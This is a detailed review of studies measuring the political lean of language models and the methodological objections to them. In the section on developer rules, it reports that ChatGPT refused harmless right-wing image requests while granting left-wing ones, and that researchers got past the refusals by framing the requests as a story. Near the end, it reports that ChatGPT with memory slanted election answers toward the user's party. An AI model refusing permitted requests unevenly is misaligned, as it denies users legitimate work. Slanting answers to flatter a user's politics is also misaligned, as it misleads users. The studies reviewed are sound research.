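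For each of 19 other questions, Motoki and colleagues calculated the mean answer of GPT-4, the public, the left and the right, on a scale from 0 to 1. They fitted straight lines to see how closely the means rose and fell together across questions. The slope of GPT-4's means against the left's was 0.752, so when the left's mean was 0.10 higher on one question than on another, GPT-4's was about 0.075 higher. The public's slope against the left was 0.447. The slopes against the right's means were close to zero for both GPT-4 (0.056) and the public (0.051). Motoki and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's average American is further left than the real one.

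The slopes are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a slope measures how much a model's mean changes with the left's, not how close the two are. If a model's mean were always 0.2 above the left's, the slope would be 1, but the model would never agree with the left. Where the left's mean is 0.50, the study's fitted lines put GPT-4 at 0.41 and the public at 0.46. The public is closer to the left than GPT-4 is wherever the left's mean is between about 0.34 and 0.68, and GPT-4 is closer outside that range. Similarly, a slope near zero does not show that the public has little in common with the right, since the public includes the right.

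With only 19 questions, chance could also explain the difference between the slopes. The slopes differ by 0.305, and their standard errors, which measure how much each slope would vary by chance, are 0.164 and 0.070. By a rough calculation that is not in the study, the difference is about 1.7 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent. Researchers usually want a ratio of about two before they rule out chance. The estimates are not independent, because both lines use the same questions and the same left-wing answers, so the correct ratio could be higher or lower.

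The study also compares only averages. Repeating the quiz 200 times gave a stable average but did not test whether GPT-4's answers were as divided as the public's.

### Forty-three models among 60,000 voters

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. A 2026 revision includes models from that year, such as GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

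To compare the models with voters, the researchers used 46 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which 60,000 people had answered. The questions cover subjects including abortion, climate change, government spending, guns, health care, immigration and policing. The researchers told each model to pretend to be a US voter and reply with a single word, usually "Support" or "Oppose". The prompt gave no party, age or race, so it was closer than a detailed persona would be to asking for the model's default answer.

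The researchers then reduced each set of 46 answers to a single score using principal component analysis. This method gives every question a weight and adds up the weighted answers:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₆*x*₄₆

Here *x*ₖ is a respondent's answer to question *k* minus the average answer, and *w*ₖ is the question's weight. The method chooses the weights that spread the respondents out as much as possible, without anyone having to label answers as liberal or conservative. Americans who support one liberal policy tend to support others, so the widest spread runs from left to right. Strong Democrats average about −3 on the resulting scale and strong Republicans about +4.2. The scale captures 32% of the variation in people's answers, so two people with the same score can still disagree about a lot.

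All 41 models in this part of the study fell on the Democratic side. The most liberal, including GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM 5 Turbo, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The most conservative, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Haiku, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

Aldahoul and colleagues also scored the models on each issue separately, on a scale where the average strong Democrat is 0 and the average strong Republican is 1. The median voter was at about 0.30. Roughly half of the models' positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican.

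A model can land to the left of the average strong Democrat without giving any answer that most strong Democrats would reject. Suppose 80% of strong Democrats support each of ten liberal proposals, so that the average strong Democrat supports eight. A model that always gives their most common answer will support all ten. Part of the gap may arise because the model's answers vary less than people's do, a pattern Santurkar and colleagues had already found in text-davinci-003.

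The models also gave some conservative answers. Aldahoul and colleagues coded conservative answers as +1 and liberal ones as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers, which is 0 for someone who always takes the same side and 1 for someone who takes each side equally often. The variance averaged 0.60 for models and 0.61 for strong partisans, and was about 0.79 for the median voter. A liberal-leaning model with a variance of 0.60 gives the liberal answer to 37 or 38 of the 46 questions, or about 82%.

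The lean also depended on the issue. On health care, government spending, climate and welfare, a large majority of models were to the left of strong Democrats. On guns, immigration and taxes, most were between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Mistral Large, a French model, took liberal positions on health care, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Of the eight models the researchers compared in detail, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini on climate.

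These results show where the models fall among voters, but not how well any model matches the public's opinion distribution. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so each model gave essentially one fixed answer per question, as the imagined respondent Maya did.

### The same models voting on bills and court cases

The models looked much more moderate when Aldahoul and colleagues compared them with politicians. They asked the models to vote as members of the House of Representatives on 1,221 bills and resolutions from 2007 onwards, then placed them on a scale built from the votes of 1,327 real members of Congress. On the scale's main dimension, which separates the parties, the models were spread over nearly the whole space between Democrats and Republicans. On a second dimension, which political scientists usually link to civil rights and social justice, most models were more liberal than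 the median Democrat.

Some models moved from one end of the ranking to the other. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when it voted on bills and among the most liberal when it answered as a voter. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. A left-to-right ranking of models may therefore change when the questions and role change.

The models' positions on bills may be a poor measure of their politics. A survey question usually makes clear what the respondent would be supporting, but the description of a bill often doesn't reveal which party is for it. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the models' votes scattered between the two parties' majority positions. In a similar test on 1,749 Supreme Court cases, the models sided with Republican and Democratic appointees about equally often. A model that cannot tell which position belongs to which side will end up near the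 middle, however it would answer a plain question about the same policy. The Cooperative Election Study is therefore the better guide to how models answer surveys, but it does not show how they would act in a legislature.

### Newer models compared with full opinion distributions

Two studies from 2026 compared models with the full spread of Pew answers. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) is the closer of the two to the original OpinionQA test. They gave 1,506 Pew questions to GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and used the probabilities of the answer letters as its opinion distribution.

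GPT-4.1's answers matched those of liberals (0.717) more closely than those of the public (0.688) or conservatives (0.660). They also matched Democrats (0.709) more closely than Republicans (0.662). The pattern was very similar for text-davinci-003, where the gap between liberals and the public was 0.021, compared with 0.029 for GPT-4.1. Small differences in the prompts could explain the wider gap, so it does not show that the lean has grown. But GPT-4.1 was no better than the older model at matching the public, despite more than two years of progress in other areas.

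Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had models answer 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey in their own words, as if in an interview, rather than by choosing a letter. Another model then sorted each reply into one of Pew's four answer categories. The researchers tested three base models from the Qwen and Olmo families alongside their tuned versions, and compared the answers with those of the public and six groups.

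The base models were closer to the human distributions in every comparison. Converted into alignment scores, their results averaged 0.85 to 0.86, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the tuned models. Two of the three tuned models scored below 0.81, the score for an even spread over the four answers. The tuned models' replies were also far more alike, even though the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5 to make them vary more. These averages combine liberal, conservative and other groups, so they don't measure the direction of a lean, but they do show that tuned models also lose variety when their answers aren't lettered.

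### What tuning changes

Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison between base and tuned models with three openly available families: Falcon 3 (United Arab Emirates), Llama 3.1 70B (United States) and Qwen 2.5 7B (China). They asked both versions of each model the Cooperative Election Study questions ten times and took the most common answer to each.

| Model family | Shift to the left, 2022 questions | Shift to the left, 2024 questions |
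|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

Strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about 7.3 points apart on the 2022 scale, so Qwen moved almost half that distance. After tuning, all three models scored around −2.75 on the 2022 questions, close to the average strong Democrat at −3.06. The base models were mostly near people who lean towards neither party, except for Llama, which already scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats.

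Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it. Their results fit this well, but a central score does not prove that a base model is politically moderate. The base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, as a model that had not understood the questions would also do. They were not simply guessing, because their answers mostly stayed the same when the researchers reversed the options. Still, tuning may have partly revealed a lean that the base models expressed less consistently.

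In one test, tuning barely changed a model's liberal lean. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios about subjects such as unionising at work and free health care. Other models scored the values in their replies from −100 for the most conservative to +100 for the most liberal. The base version of Qwen scored 25.7 and the tuned version 26.1. A story about a workplace dispute gives a base model much more context than a one-line policy question, which may bring out a lean that short questions miss. But the comparison involves only one model family and 20 scenarios, so it is weaker evidence than the three large shifts on survey questions.

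### Political content in the training data

If base models already lean left in some settings, the cause may be their training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three openly documented models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset.

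The imbalance was larger in the tuning data. In the main dataset for Olmo 3's first training phase, 3.8% of documents leaned left and 2.2% leaned right, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. The ratio was 6.3 to 1 in the examples for supervised fine-tuning (2.3% and 0.4%) and 4.5 to 1 in the data for preference tuning. The classifier may have understated the imbalance, because it missed more of the left-leaning articles than of the right-leaning ones when the researchers tested it on news articles labelled by people.

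Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the training documents with the models' own positions on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and the environment. The two were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.88), and the correlation already appeared in most of the base models. They measured the models' positions with 239 statements from European voting guides, so the result may not carry over exactly to American surveys. The comparison also covered only eight issues, and a correlation cannot show that the documents caused the positions.

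These findings are compatible with a large shift during tuning. Before tuning, a model can imitate writers of any politics. Tuning trains it to respond as one consistent assistant, using examples in which left-leaning content is several times as common as right-leaning content. On this account, the model would learn a range of opinions from its training text, and tuning would determine which ones it expresses.

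Graham and colleagues showed that a small amount of tuning data can change a model's political position. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics, written in dry academic prose. One set of answers favoured free markets, another favoured government intervention and a third was balanced. None mentioned parties or politicians, and all passed OpenAI's moderation checks. They trained other versions on 100 conversations about musical taste, in which the assistant preferred either country music, or pop, indie and hip-hop.

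| GPT-4.1 after further training on | Score with liberals | Score with the public | Score with conservatives | Score with Democrats minus score with Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.717 | 0.688 | 0.660 | +0.047 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.711 | 0.669 | 0.629 | +0.072 |
| Balanced economics | 0.730 | 0.708 | 0.686 | +0.034 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.717 | 0.708 | 0.701 | +0.008 |
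| Pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.708 | 0.663 | 0.620 | +0.076 |
| Country music | 0.618 | 0.644 | 0.672 | −0.058 |

Training on right-leaning economics almost erased the model's lean towards Democrats, and training on country music reversed it. The training also changed answers on unrelated subjects. On Pew's 2020 poll about guns, the model trained on left-leaning economics was closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 0.21, while the model trained on right-leaning economics was closer to Republicans by 0.03. But the two models' answers barely differed on race, automation and trust in science.

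The left-leaning training widened the gap by lowering the model's scores with the public and conservatives much more than its score with liberals.

The music result is relevant to where the lean comes from because the training conversations had no policy content. The model had apparently learned which political opinions tend to go with which tastes, and adopted the opinions along with the tastes. Commercial tuning might work in a similar way. A model trained to write like a polite, well-educated professional may take on the opinions common among such people, even if its developers did not intend to teach it politics. This is speculation, since Graham and colleagues did not study how OpenAI had tuned the original model, but it would fit the educated and secular profile of text-davinci-003.

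### The opinions of human raters

Human raters are an obvious possible source of the liberal lean, since the ones Santurkar and colleagues described were mostly young and college-educated. Raters' preferences can reach a language model through a reward model, which learns from their ratings and then scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences. The models scored 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three gave higher scores to the left-leaning statements on average. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the statements, and if it made a better case for the left, the reward models may have been responding to the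 quality of the writing.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) found a very different pattern using Pew questions. Yang had seven reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions, turned the scores into opinion distributions and compared these with 60 groups of Americans. The distributions best matched the opinions of Southerners with less formal education, and matched groups with more extreme political views less closely. Two of the reward models, UltraRM and one from the OpenAssistant project, also appear in the study by Fulay and colleagues.

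The same reward model can therefore prefer left-leaning statements and still resemble less-educated Southerners on a survey, possibly because the two tests measure different things. Fulay and colleagues compared the scores of two opposing statements, which shows the direction of a model's political lean. In Yang's test, a reward model that scored every answer about the same would produce a nearly even distribution, which would match whichever groups were most divided. Even so, Yang's result makes it hard to argue that reward models simply pass on the opinions of young graduates.

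The raters' views also cannot easily explain why models from different countries give such similar answers. Falcon, Llama and Qwen came from three developers with no documented shared workforce, yet tuning moved all three to nearly the same political position. The models may have picked up the lean from one another, since developers often train new models on the output of older ones. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests this as a likely reason for left-leaning answers from Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Training on other models' output could have spread the lean whether it began with one company's raters or somewhere else.

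### Questions with a factual component

Some survey questions are partly about facts. For example, the question of whether human activity is warming the climate has a correct answer, and a model trained to be accurate will give it. If liberals choose that answer more often, the model will look more liberal on this question even if it has no political preference.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether training for truth alone makes a model lean left. They took four collections of statements about science, Wikipedia entries and everyday facts, and removed the few items with political content. They then trained new reward models of three sizes on each collection to prefer true statements to false ones. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model gave higher average scores to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

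The researchers could not explain this. They checked whether true statements and left-leaning ones merely shared certain words or phrases, but this could account for the result with only one of the four collections.

The truth-trained models preferred left-leaning statements most strongly on labour unions, and less strongly on climate change than on immigration. They preferred right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty. This pattern doesn't fit the simple explanation that the facts favour liberals, because the models should then have leaned furthest left on subjects with the most scientific evidence, such as climate change.

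Factual questions probably add to the liberal lean on a broad survey like OpinionQA, but they cannot account for all of it. Most of the Cooperative Election Study questions are about whether to support a policy, and most models were to the left of strong Democrats on subjects including welfare and government spending. A model can know all the relevant facts about welfare spending without having a reason to support more of it.

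### Rules set by developers

Companies also decide directly how their models should handle politics, through tuning or a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). Khetan and Khetan quote a system prompt from xAI, which says that if a user tries to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok may ignore the user's restrictions and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

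Such rules can affect the left and the right differently. When Motoki and colleagues asked ChatGPT for images on political themes, it refused some requests for a right-wing perspective but none for a left-wing one. They then got it to produce the refused images by putting the request in a story. They found nothing obviously offensive in the images, so the rule or training behind the refusals had blocked harmless content.

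Rules best explain the differences between companies' models, especially when a model departs from its usual pattern on one subject. For example, The Decoder reports that Grok leaned left on many subjects but took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matched Musk's. But rules are a poor explanation for the lean that the models share. Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built its model Arya on conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning arguments far more often than right-leaning ones.

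No study has separated these causes within a single commercial model, because outsiders can't see the training data, the ratings or most of the rules. The evidence is strongest that the lean becomes large and consistent during tuning, and much weaker on which part of tuning is responsible.

### Answers to ordinary questions

Motoki and colleagues looked for the lean outside surveys. They had GPT-4 write short texts on the quiz's themes from an average, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective, and used another language model to measure how similar the texts were. On most themes, the "average" text was more like the left-wing one, but on American military supremacy it was more like the right-wing one. This test compares GPT-4's "average" texts only with its own left-wing and right-wing texts, so it cannot show how far any of them were from real public opinion.

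Aldahoul and colleagues selected 1,019 conversations about politics from a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations and gave the users' opening questions to five newer models. Three other models classified each answer as conservative, liberal or neutral. The table shows the majority classifications for the 883 questions on which all three returned a valid result.

| Model | Conservative (%) | Neutral (%) | Liberal (%) |
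|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 6.5 | 80.8 | 12.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4 | 66.2 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1 | 79.4 | 16.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 79.6 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9 | 76.2 | 20.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0 | 64.4 | 29.6 |

All the models gave more liberal answers than conservative ones, but most of their answers were neutral. The liberal lean was clearest on topics such as criminal justice, racial equality and economic inequality. Grok gave both liberal and conservative answers more often than the other models did, and it was the only model that leaned conservative on war and the military.

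The judges behind these verdicts agreed with one another only moderately, and two of the three came from Anthropic and Mistral, whose models were also being judged. Language models may also rate balanced text as liberal. When Khetan and Khetan gave their own three judges a deliberately balanced reply, they scored it an average of 15.5 points to the liberal side of zero. In their role-play test, seven of the eight models scored between 25 and 39, so some of that lean may come from the judges. Grok, the eighth, scored −8, which was not significantly different from zero.

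The lean is much more visible when the questions are openly controversial. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a June 2026 Washington Post test of whether six models gave balanced responses to such questions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Arya in 50%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the other 93%.

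These percentages are several times higher than the share of liberal answers in the real conversations, where users asked many questions about history or international affairs that did not require the model to take a side. How often users encounter the lean therefore depends heavily on what they ask. Gemini's result shows that a developer can largely remove one-sided answers, but a model that always presents both sides may still lean left when it has to choose one answer on a survey.

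The Post measured how balanced the answers were, not whether the models agreed with the public. A model that argues only for a left-leaning policy is one-sided, but it agrees with the majority if 70% of Americans support that policy. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, according to Gallup polls that The Decoder cites.

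In all of these tests, the model had no information about the person asking. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, and researchers at Princeton University examined what difference this makes. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans in five states asked ChatGPT questions about the midterm elections through their own accounts. They asked each question twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off, in the four days up to the election. Two other models, which were not told which answers had used memory, rated the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from Democratic to Republican.

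With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, a small but statistically significant shift. Individual answers sometimes changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer with memory off, but a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with memory on. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation, both with memory on. The slant usually came from what the answers emphasised.

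The Princeton results are preliminary, and they measure how memory changes ChatGPT's answers, not how those answers compare with the public's. They do mean that ChatGPT's default answer varies slightly between users. The liberal lean may be slightly weaker for conservatives who use it regularly, and slightly stronger for liberals, than a test without memory would suggest.

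## The objection that the match with liberals is an artefact of the test

Sceptics accept that some models' answers match those of liberals more closely than those of the public, but they doubt that the scores measure anything political. A model's tendencies in choosing from lists of lettered options could alone bring its answers close to those of some group, whatever that group's opinions are.

### Answers that follow the letter

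*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) makes the most thorough case for this view. The researchers used 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, an annual US Census Bureau survey. The questions cover topics such as sex, citizenship, health insurance, income and whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months. The human answers came from the records of about 3.2 million people. The researchers put the questions to 43 base and tuned models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, and read the probabilities of the answer letters, as Santurkar and colleagues had done.

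People's answers are much more evenly spread on some of these questions than on others. The population divides almost equally by sex, for example, but few people have given birth in the past year. Yet each base model's answers had similar entropy on every question, and entropy varied much more between models than between questions. A question's content seemed to have little effect on how evenly a model spread its answers.

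To find out what did have an effect, the researchers changed the order of the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They then measured each model's A-bias, which is how much more often it chooses the option labelled A than it would if the letters made no difference:

A-bias = (share of choices that fall on label A, averaged over answer orders) − 1/*k*

Here *k* is the number of options. A model that responds only to the content has an A-bias of 0, because each answer is labelled A equally often. On a yes-or-no question, A-bias ranges from −0.5 for a model that never picks A to 0.5 for one that always does. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

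The option labelled A usually comes first, so the researchers shuffled letters and positions separately for a group of base models. Both mattered, but the letter affected more questions than the position. The researchers suspected that models tend to choose "A" because it is also a common word at the start of English sentences. When they replaced the label B with I, which is even more common there, small models tended to choose I. With labels such as R, S and N, the bias toward particular letters weakened somewhat, but the bias toward particular positions grew.

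### Averaging over every order

Survey researchers have long shuffled answer choices to cancel out the effects of order, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did the same with models. They asked each question with its choices in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders if there were too many, and averaged the probability of each answer.

They illustrate the method with the question about giving birth. When A means "yes", the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B a probability of 0.11. When A means "no", it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. After rescaling, the share of "yes" is 88% in the first order and 16% in the second, and the average is 52%. Either order alone would suggest that the model describes a population in which most people, or few people, have just had a baby. The average shows that the model barely distinguishes between the two answers.

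After this adjustment, the base models' answers were almost perfectly even on every question. The tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still generally more even than people's. Every model's answers were closer to an even spread than to those of the US population or any state. GPT-4's answers were the most like people's, but they were closer to the census figures than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. Tuning brought answers clearly closer to the census only in models above 70 billion parameters.

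A model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options will best match whichever groups have the most evenly spread answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern among the 50 states. They found it again in opinion surveys, using the OpinionQA questions with their 60 American groups and about 2,300 questions from international surveys with 60 national populations. In both, the more even a group's answers were, the better the models matched it.

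This explains some of the OpinionQA results without reference to whose writing a model learned from. The base models in the original study best matched moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. Of the ideology, income and religious groups, these have the most even answers. All the models poorly matched people aged 65 and over and widowed people, who have the least even answers of the age and marital groups.

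Three tuned models, Llama 2 70B Chat and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct, did not fit the pattern on the Pew questions at first. With the answer options in their original order, the models' scores did not depend on how evenly a group's answers were spread. After the researchers averaged over answer orders, all three models' scores followed the same trend as the base models' scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups after training with human feedback could also be an artefact.

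### How a model can be both certain and evenly spread

Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that tuned models spread their answers too evenly. The same model can produce both results, although they seem to conflict.

Suppose a model answers a question with four options by always picking the one labelled A, whatever it says. With the options in any single order, the model gives the same answer 100% of the time, so its entropy is 0 bits. Across all possible orders, each option is labelled A a quarter of the time, so the averaged answers are 25/25/25/25, with an entropy of 2 bits, the highest possible.

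Aldahoul and colleagues found a real model of this kind when they compared base models with their tuned versions. The base version of Mistral Nemo answered every policy question with whichever option came first, "Support" or "Oppose". They left it out of the comparison.

A preference for option A can't fully explain text-davinci-003's certainty. Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options, so a model that always picked A would have given random answers. Random answers best match those of people who choose the middle of the scale. On a four-option question, for example, a random answer is on average 1 step from either middle option and 1.5 steps from either end. A model with only a preference for A should therefore have matched moderates better than liberals, but text-davinci-003 matched liberals best.

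### Errors that point in different directions

Other sceptics grant that models give distinctive answers but deny that these are the answers of any social group. In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) use the term "machine bias" to mean that a model's answers on each topic fall in a narrow range far from the human answers, and that the direction of the error varies randomly from topic to topic. The preprint of the paper presents this as an alternative to the existing theses that models represent the population and that they favour particular social groups.

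*Population Fidelity* (2026) describes the design of the study by Boelaert and colleagues, which it reproduces. The human answers came from three rounds of the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, between 1995 and 2018. The four questions covered happiness, political position from left to right, religious attendance and trust in other people, each with two to ten possible answers. Boelaert and colleagues compared the language models with 687 groups of respondents on three of the questions, and with 639 on political position, because one Russian round omitted that question. They graded the errors from "very good" to "very bad", with boundaries at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. For comparison, they also used a simple statistical model to predict each group's answers from demographic traits, and tried random rearrangements of the human answers.

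They used multidimensional scaling to draw a map on which groups with similar answers lie close together. The simulated groups took up a smaller area of the map than the real ones. A model's error for a group also depended largely on how far the group's real answers were from the model's average answer. In some cases, this distance accounted for 93% to 95% of the variation in the errors (R² of 0.93 to 0.95).

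So a model gave much the same answer whichever group it was imitating, and its error was small only for groups whose own answers were close to that one. It might, for example, match young graduates on trust and elderly churchgoers on happiness. If a researcher tested it only on trust, it would appear to answer like young graduates.

Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, found similar errors when they had six models play respondents from Argentina, Britain, China and the United States. They compared the models' average answers with human averages on 15 questions, mostly about living standards and economic values. Of the 90 comparisons, 94.4% showed a statistically significant difference. A significant difference can be small, but the answer of one randomly chosen person was closer to the true average than the model's average was in 47.5% of cases, and the average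 of 16 people was closer in more than 86%.

### The party named first

A dispute in 2023 showed how much a prompt can determine the political result. Researchers had reported that ChatGPT sided with Democrats, based on 62 statements from the Political Compass, an online test that places people on an economic scale and a social scale. For each statement, their prompt asked the model for its own choice and for the choices of an average Democrat and an average Republican. They ran the questionnaire 100 times with the statements in random order, and compared the model's choices with those it attributed to each party.

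*Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a critique of the study, pointed out that the researchers had tested text-davinci-003 rather than the models behind ChatGPT at the time. When the critics asked ChatGPT for its opinion on the same statements, GPT-4 refused to give one in 84% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 53%. When they told the models to choose from a list of options, both gave a direct answer about 80% of the time.

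The critique also reports a more serious problem, found by Colin Fraser. When Fraser reversed the order in which the prompt mentioned the two parties, the model's own choices agreed with the Republican ones most of the time. Birchtree's *figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of llms* quotes Fraser as saying he found agreement with Democrats only when the prompt named them first. Shuffling the statements could not have revealed this, because the parties stayed in the same order in all 100 runs. The researchers had also put dozens of statements in a single prompt, and Fraser found strong evidence that the model eventually answered them all the same way.

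The reversal removes most of the support for that study's conclusion, but the same objection does not apply to OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues asked each question separately, did not mention parties when they collected default answers, and took the opinions of Democrats and Republicans from real people. In the 2023 study, both sides of the comparison came from the model, so a tendency to repeat a nearby answer could look like political agreement.

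### Facts about a person and opinions on policy

One reply to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues is that census questions are a poor test of political opinions. For example, one question in their prompt is whether "this person" has given birth in the past 12 months, but the prompt doesn't identify the person. This isn't a matter of opinion, and an even split between the answers may only reflect a lack of information. But on whether to ban assault rifles, a model's answers can favour one side without any information about the respondent.

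The researchers tried other prompts on the models with public weights. They mentioned the American Community Survey, asked the model to answer as a member of an American household, put the questions in the second person and set them out as an interview. The results hardly changed. They also found the link between evenness and alignment in opinion surveys, so pointing out that they used census questions does not fully answer their objection. Because they used census questions, though, the figure of 6 questions out of 25 for GPT-4 is weak evidence of how it answers questions on policy.

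### Why even answers do not favour liberals

If a model simply spread its answers evenly across the options, it would usually match the public better than it matches liberals. Combining groups that disagree produces a more even distribution, so an even spread is never further from the public than it is, on average, from the groups that make up the public. The base model davinci fits this pattern because it was closer to the public than to liberals, but text-davinci-003 and GPT-4.1 were both closer to liberals. Moderates have the most even answers of any ideological group in OpinionQA, so evenness would predict that these two models match moderates, not liberals.

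Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could answer that the match with liberals would disappear after averaging over all orders of the answer choices, as the irregular scores of the three Llama models did. But their charts of opinion survey results cover six Llama models, not text-davinci-003. The charts also show a trend across 60 groups, and a model can follow such a trend and still match liberals better than it matches conservatives whose answers are just as evenly spread.

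A model's answers can have near-maximum entropy and still lean liberal. On the earlier invented question, liberals split 50/30/10/10 and conservatives 10/10/30/50. Suppose a model answers 35/25/20/20 after averaging over orders. Its entropy is 1.96 bits out of a possible 2, so by that measure it is almost indistinguishable from a model that guesses. Yet its alignment score is 0.85 with liberals and 0.68 with conservatives. It scores highest with the public, at 0.92, because the public's answers are also fairly even.

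### The same answers after rewording

Aldahoul and colleagues checked whether the wording of their prompt had produced the liberal lean they found. They asked 92 policy questions again with five other instructions. Three only reworded the request to answer as a US voter. In the fourth, they left out the voter and asked whether the model supported the policy, and in the fifth, they asked it to answer "as an LLM".

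They measured the agreement between the old and new answers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means the answers are identical, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. If a model supports half of the policies under each instruction, its answers would agree 50% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.7 then means that 85% of the answers stayed the same.

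| Change to the instruction | Average kappa | Share of answers unchanged if chance agreement is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording, still as a voter | 0.77 | 88% |
| No voter role | 0.72 | 86% |
| Answer "as an LLM" | 0.62 | 81% |

The averages cover the 33 models that took a position on at least half of the questions under every instruction. Some of the others refused to take sides when addressed as language models. Results also varied widely among the 33. Across the three voter rewordings, the average kappa was 0.96 for GPT-4o, 0.80 for GPT 5.4 and 0.47 for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model.

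Aldahoul and colleagues describe the models' positions as essentially invariant to the verb in the instruction. That somewhat overstates their stability, since changing the verb alters about one answer in nine, but a model responding only to the form of the question would be far less stable. Kappa does not measure whether the changed answers moved left or right. If about as many moved left as right, a model's overall position would hardly change.

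### The same answers after reordering

Shuffling the options had even less effect on most models. The researchers tested this with Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two sets of answers. Across 31 models, most of them from before 2026, the median on the 2022 voter questions was 0.88, and 27 models scored above 0.7. Llama 3.2 1B scored −0.01, which means its answers under different orders agreed no more than chance would predict. Aldahoul and colleagues single it out as the exception, but Mistral Nemo (0.53) and Mistral Small (0.60) were also fairly unstable.

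This can be reconciled with the A-bias that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in every model, because the tests differ in two ways. Aldahoul and colleagues asked for a word such as "Support", so a bias toward the letter A could not affect the answers. They also recorded only each model's most likely answer. A model that puts 55% on "Support" with the options in one order and 52% in the other counts as perfectly stable by this measure, even though its averaged distribution is nearly even. A model's most likely answers can therefore lean liberal consistently while its probabilities are far too even, or too dependent on letters, to represent any group.

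The results for small models support the sceptics more. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for a model with 3.5 billion parameters, and the model's average answer moved by about a fifth of the scale. Human respondents also react to the order of answers, but usually much less. Any study that gives a small model the answers in only one order may be measuring mostly the effect of that order.

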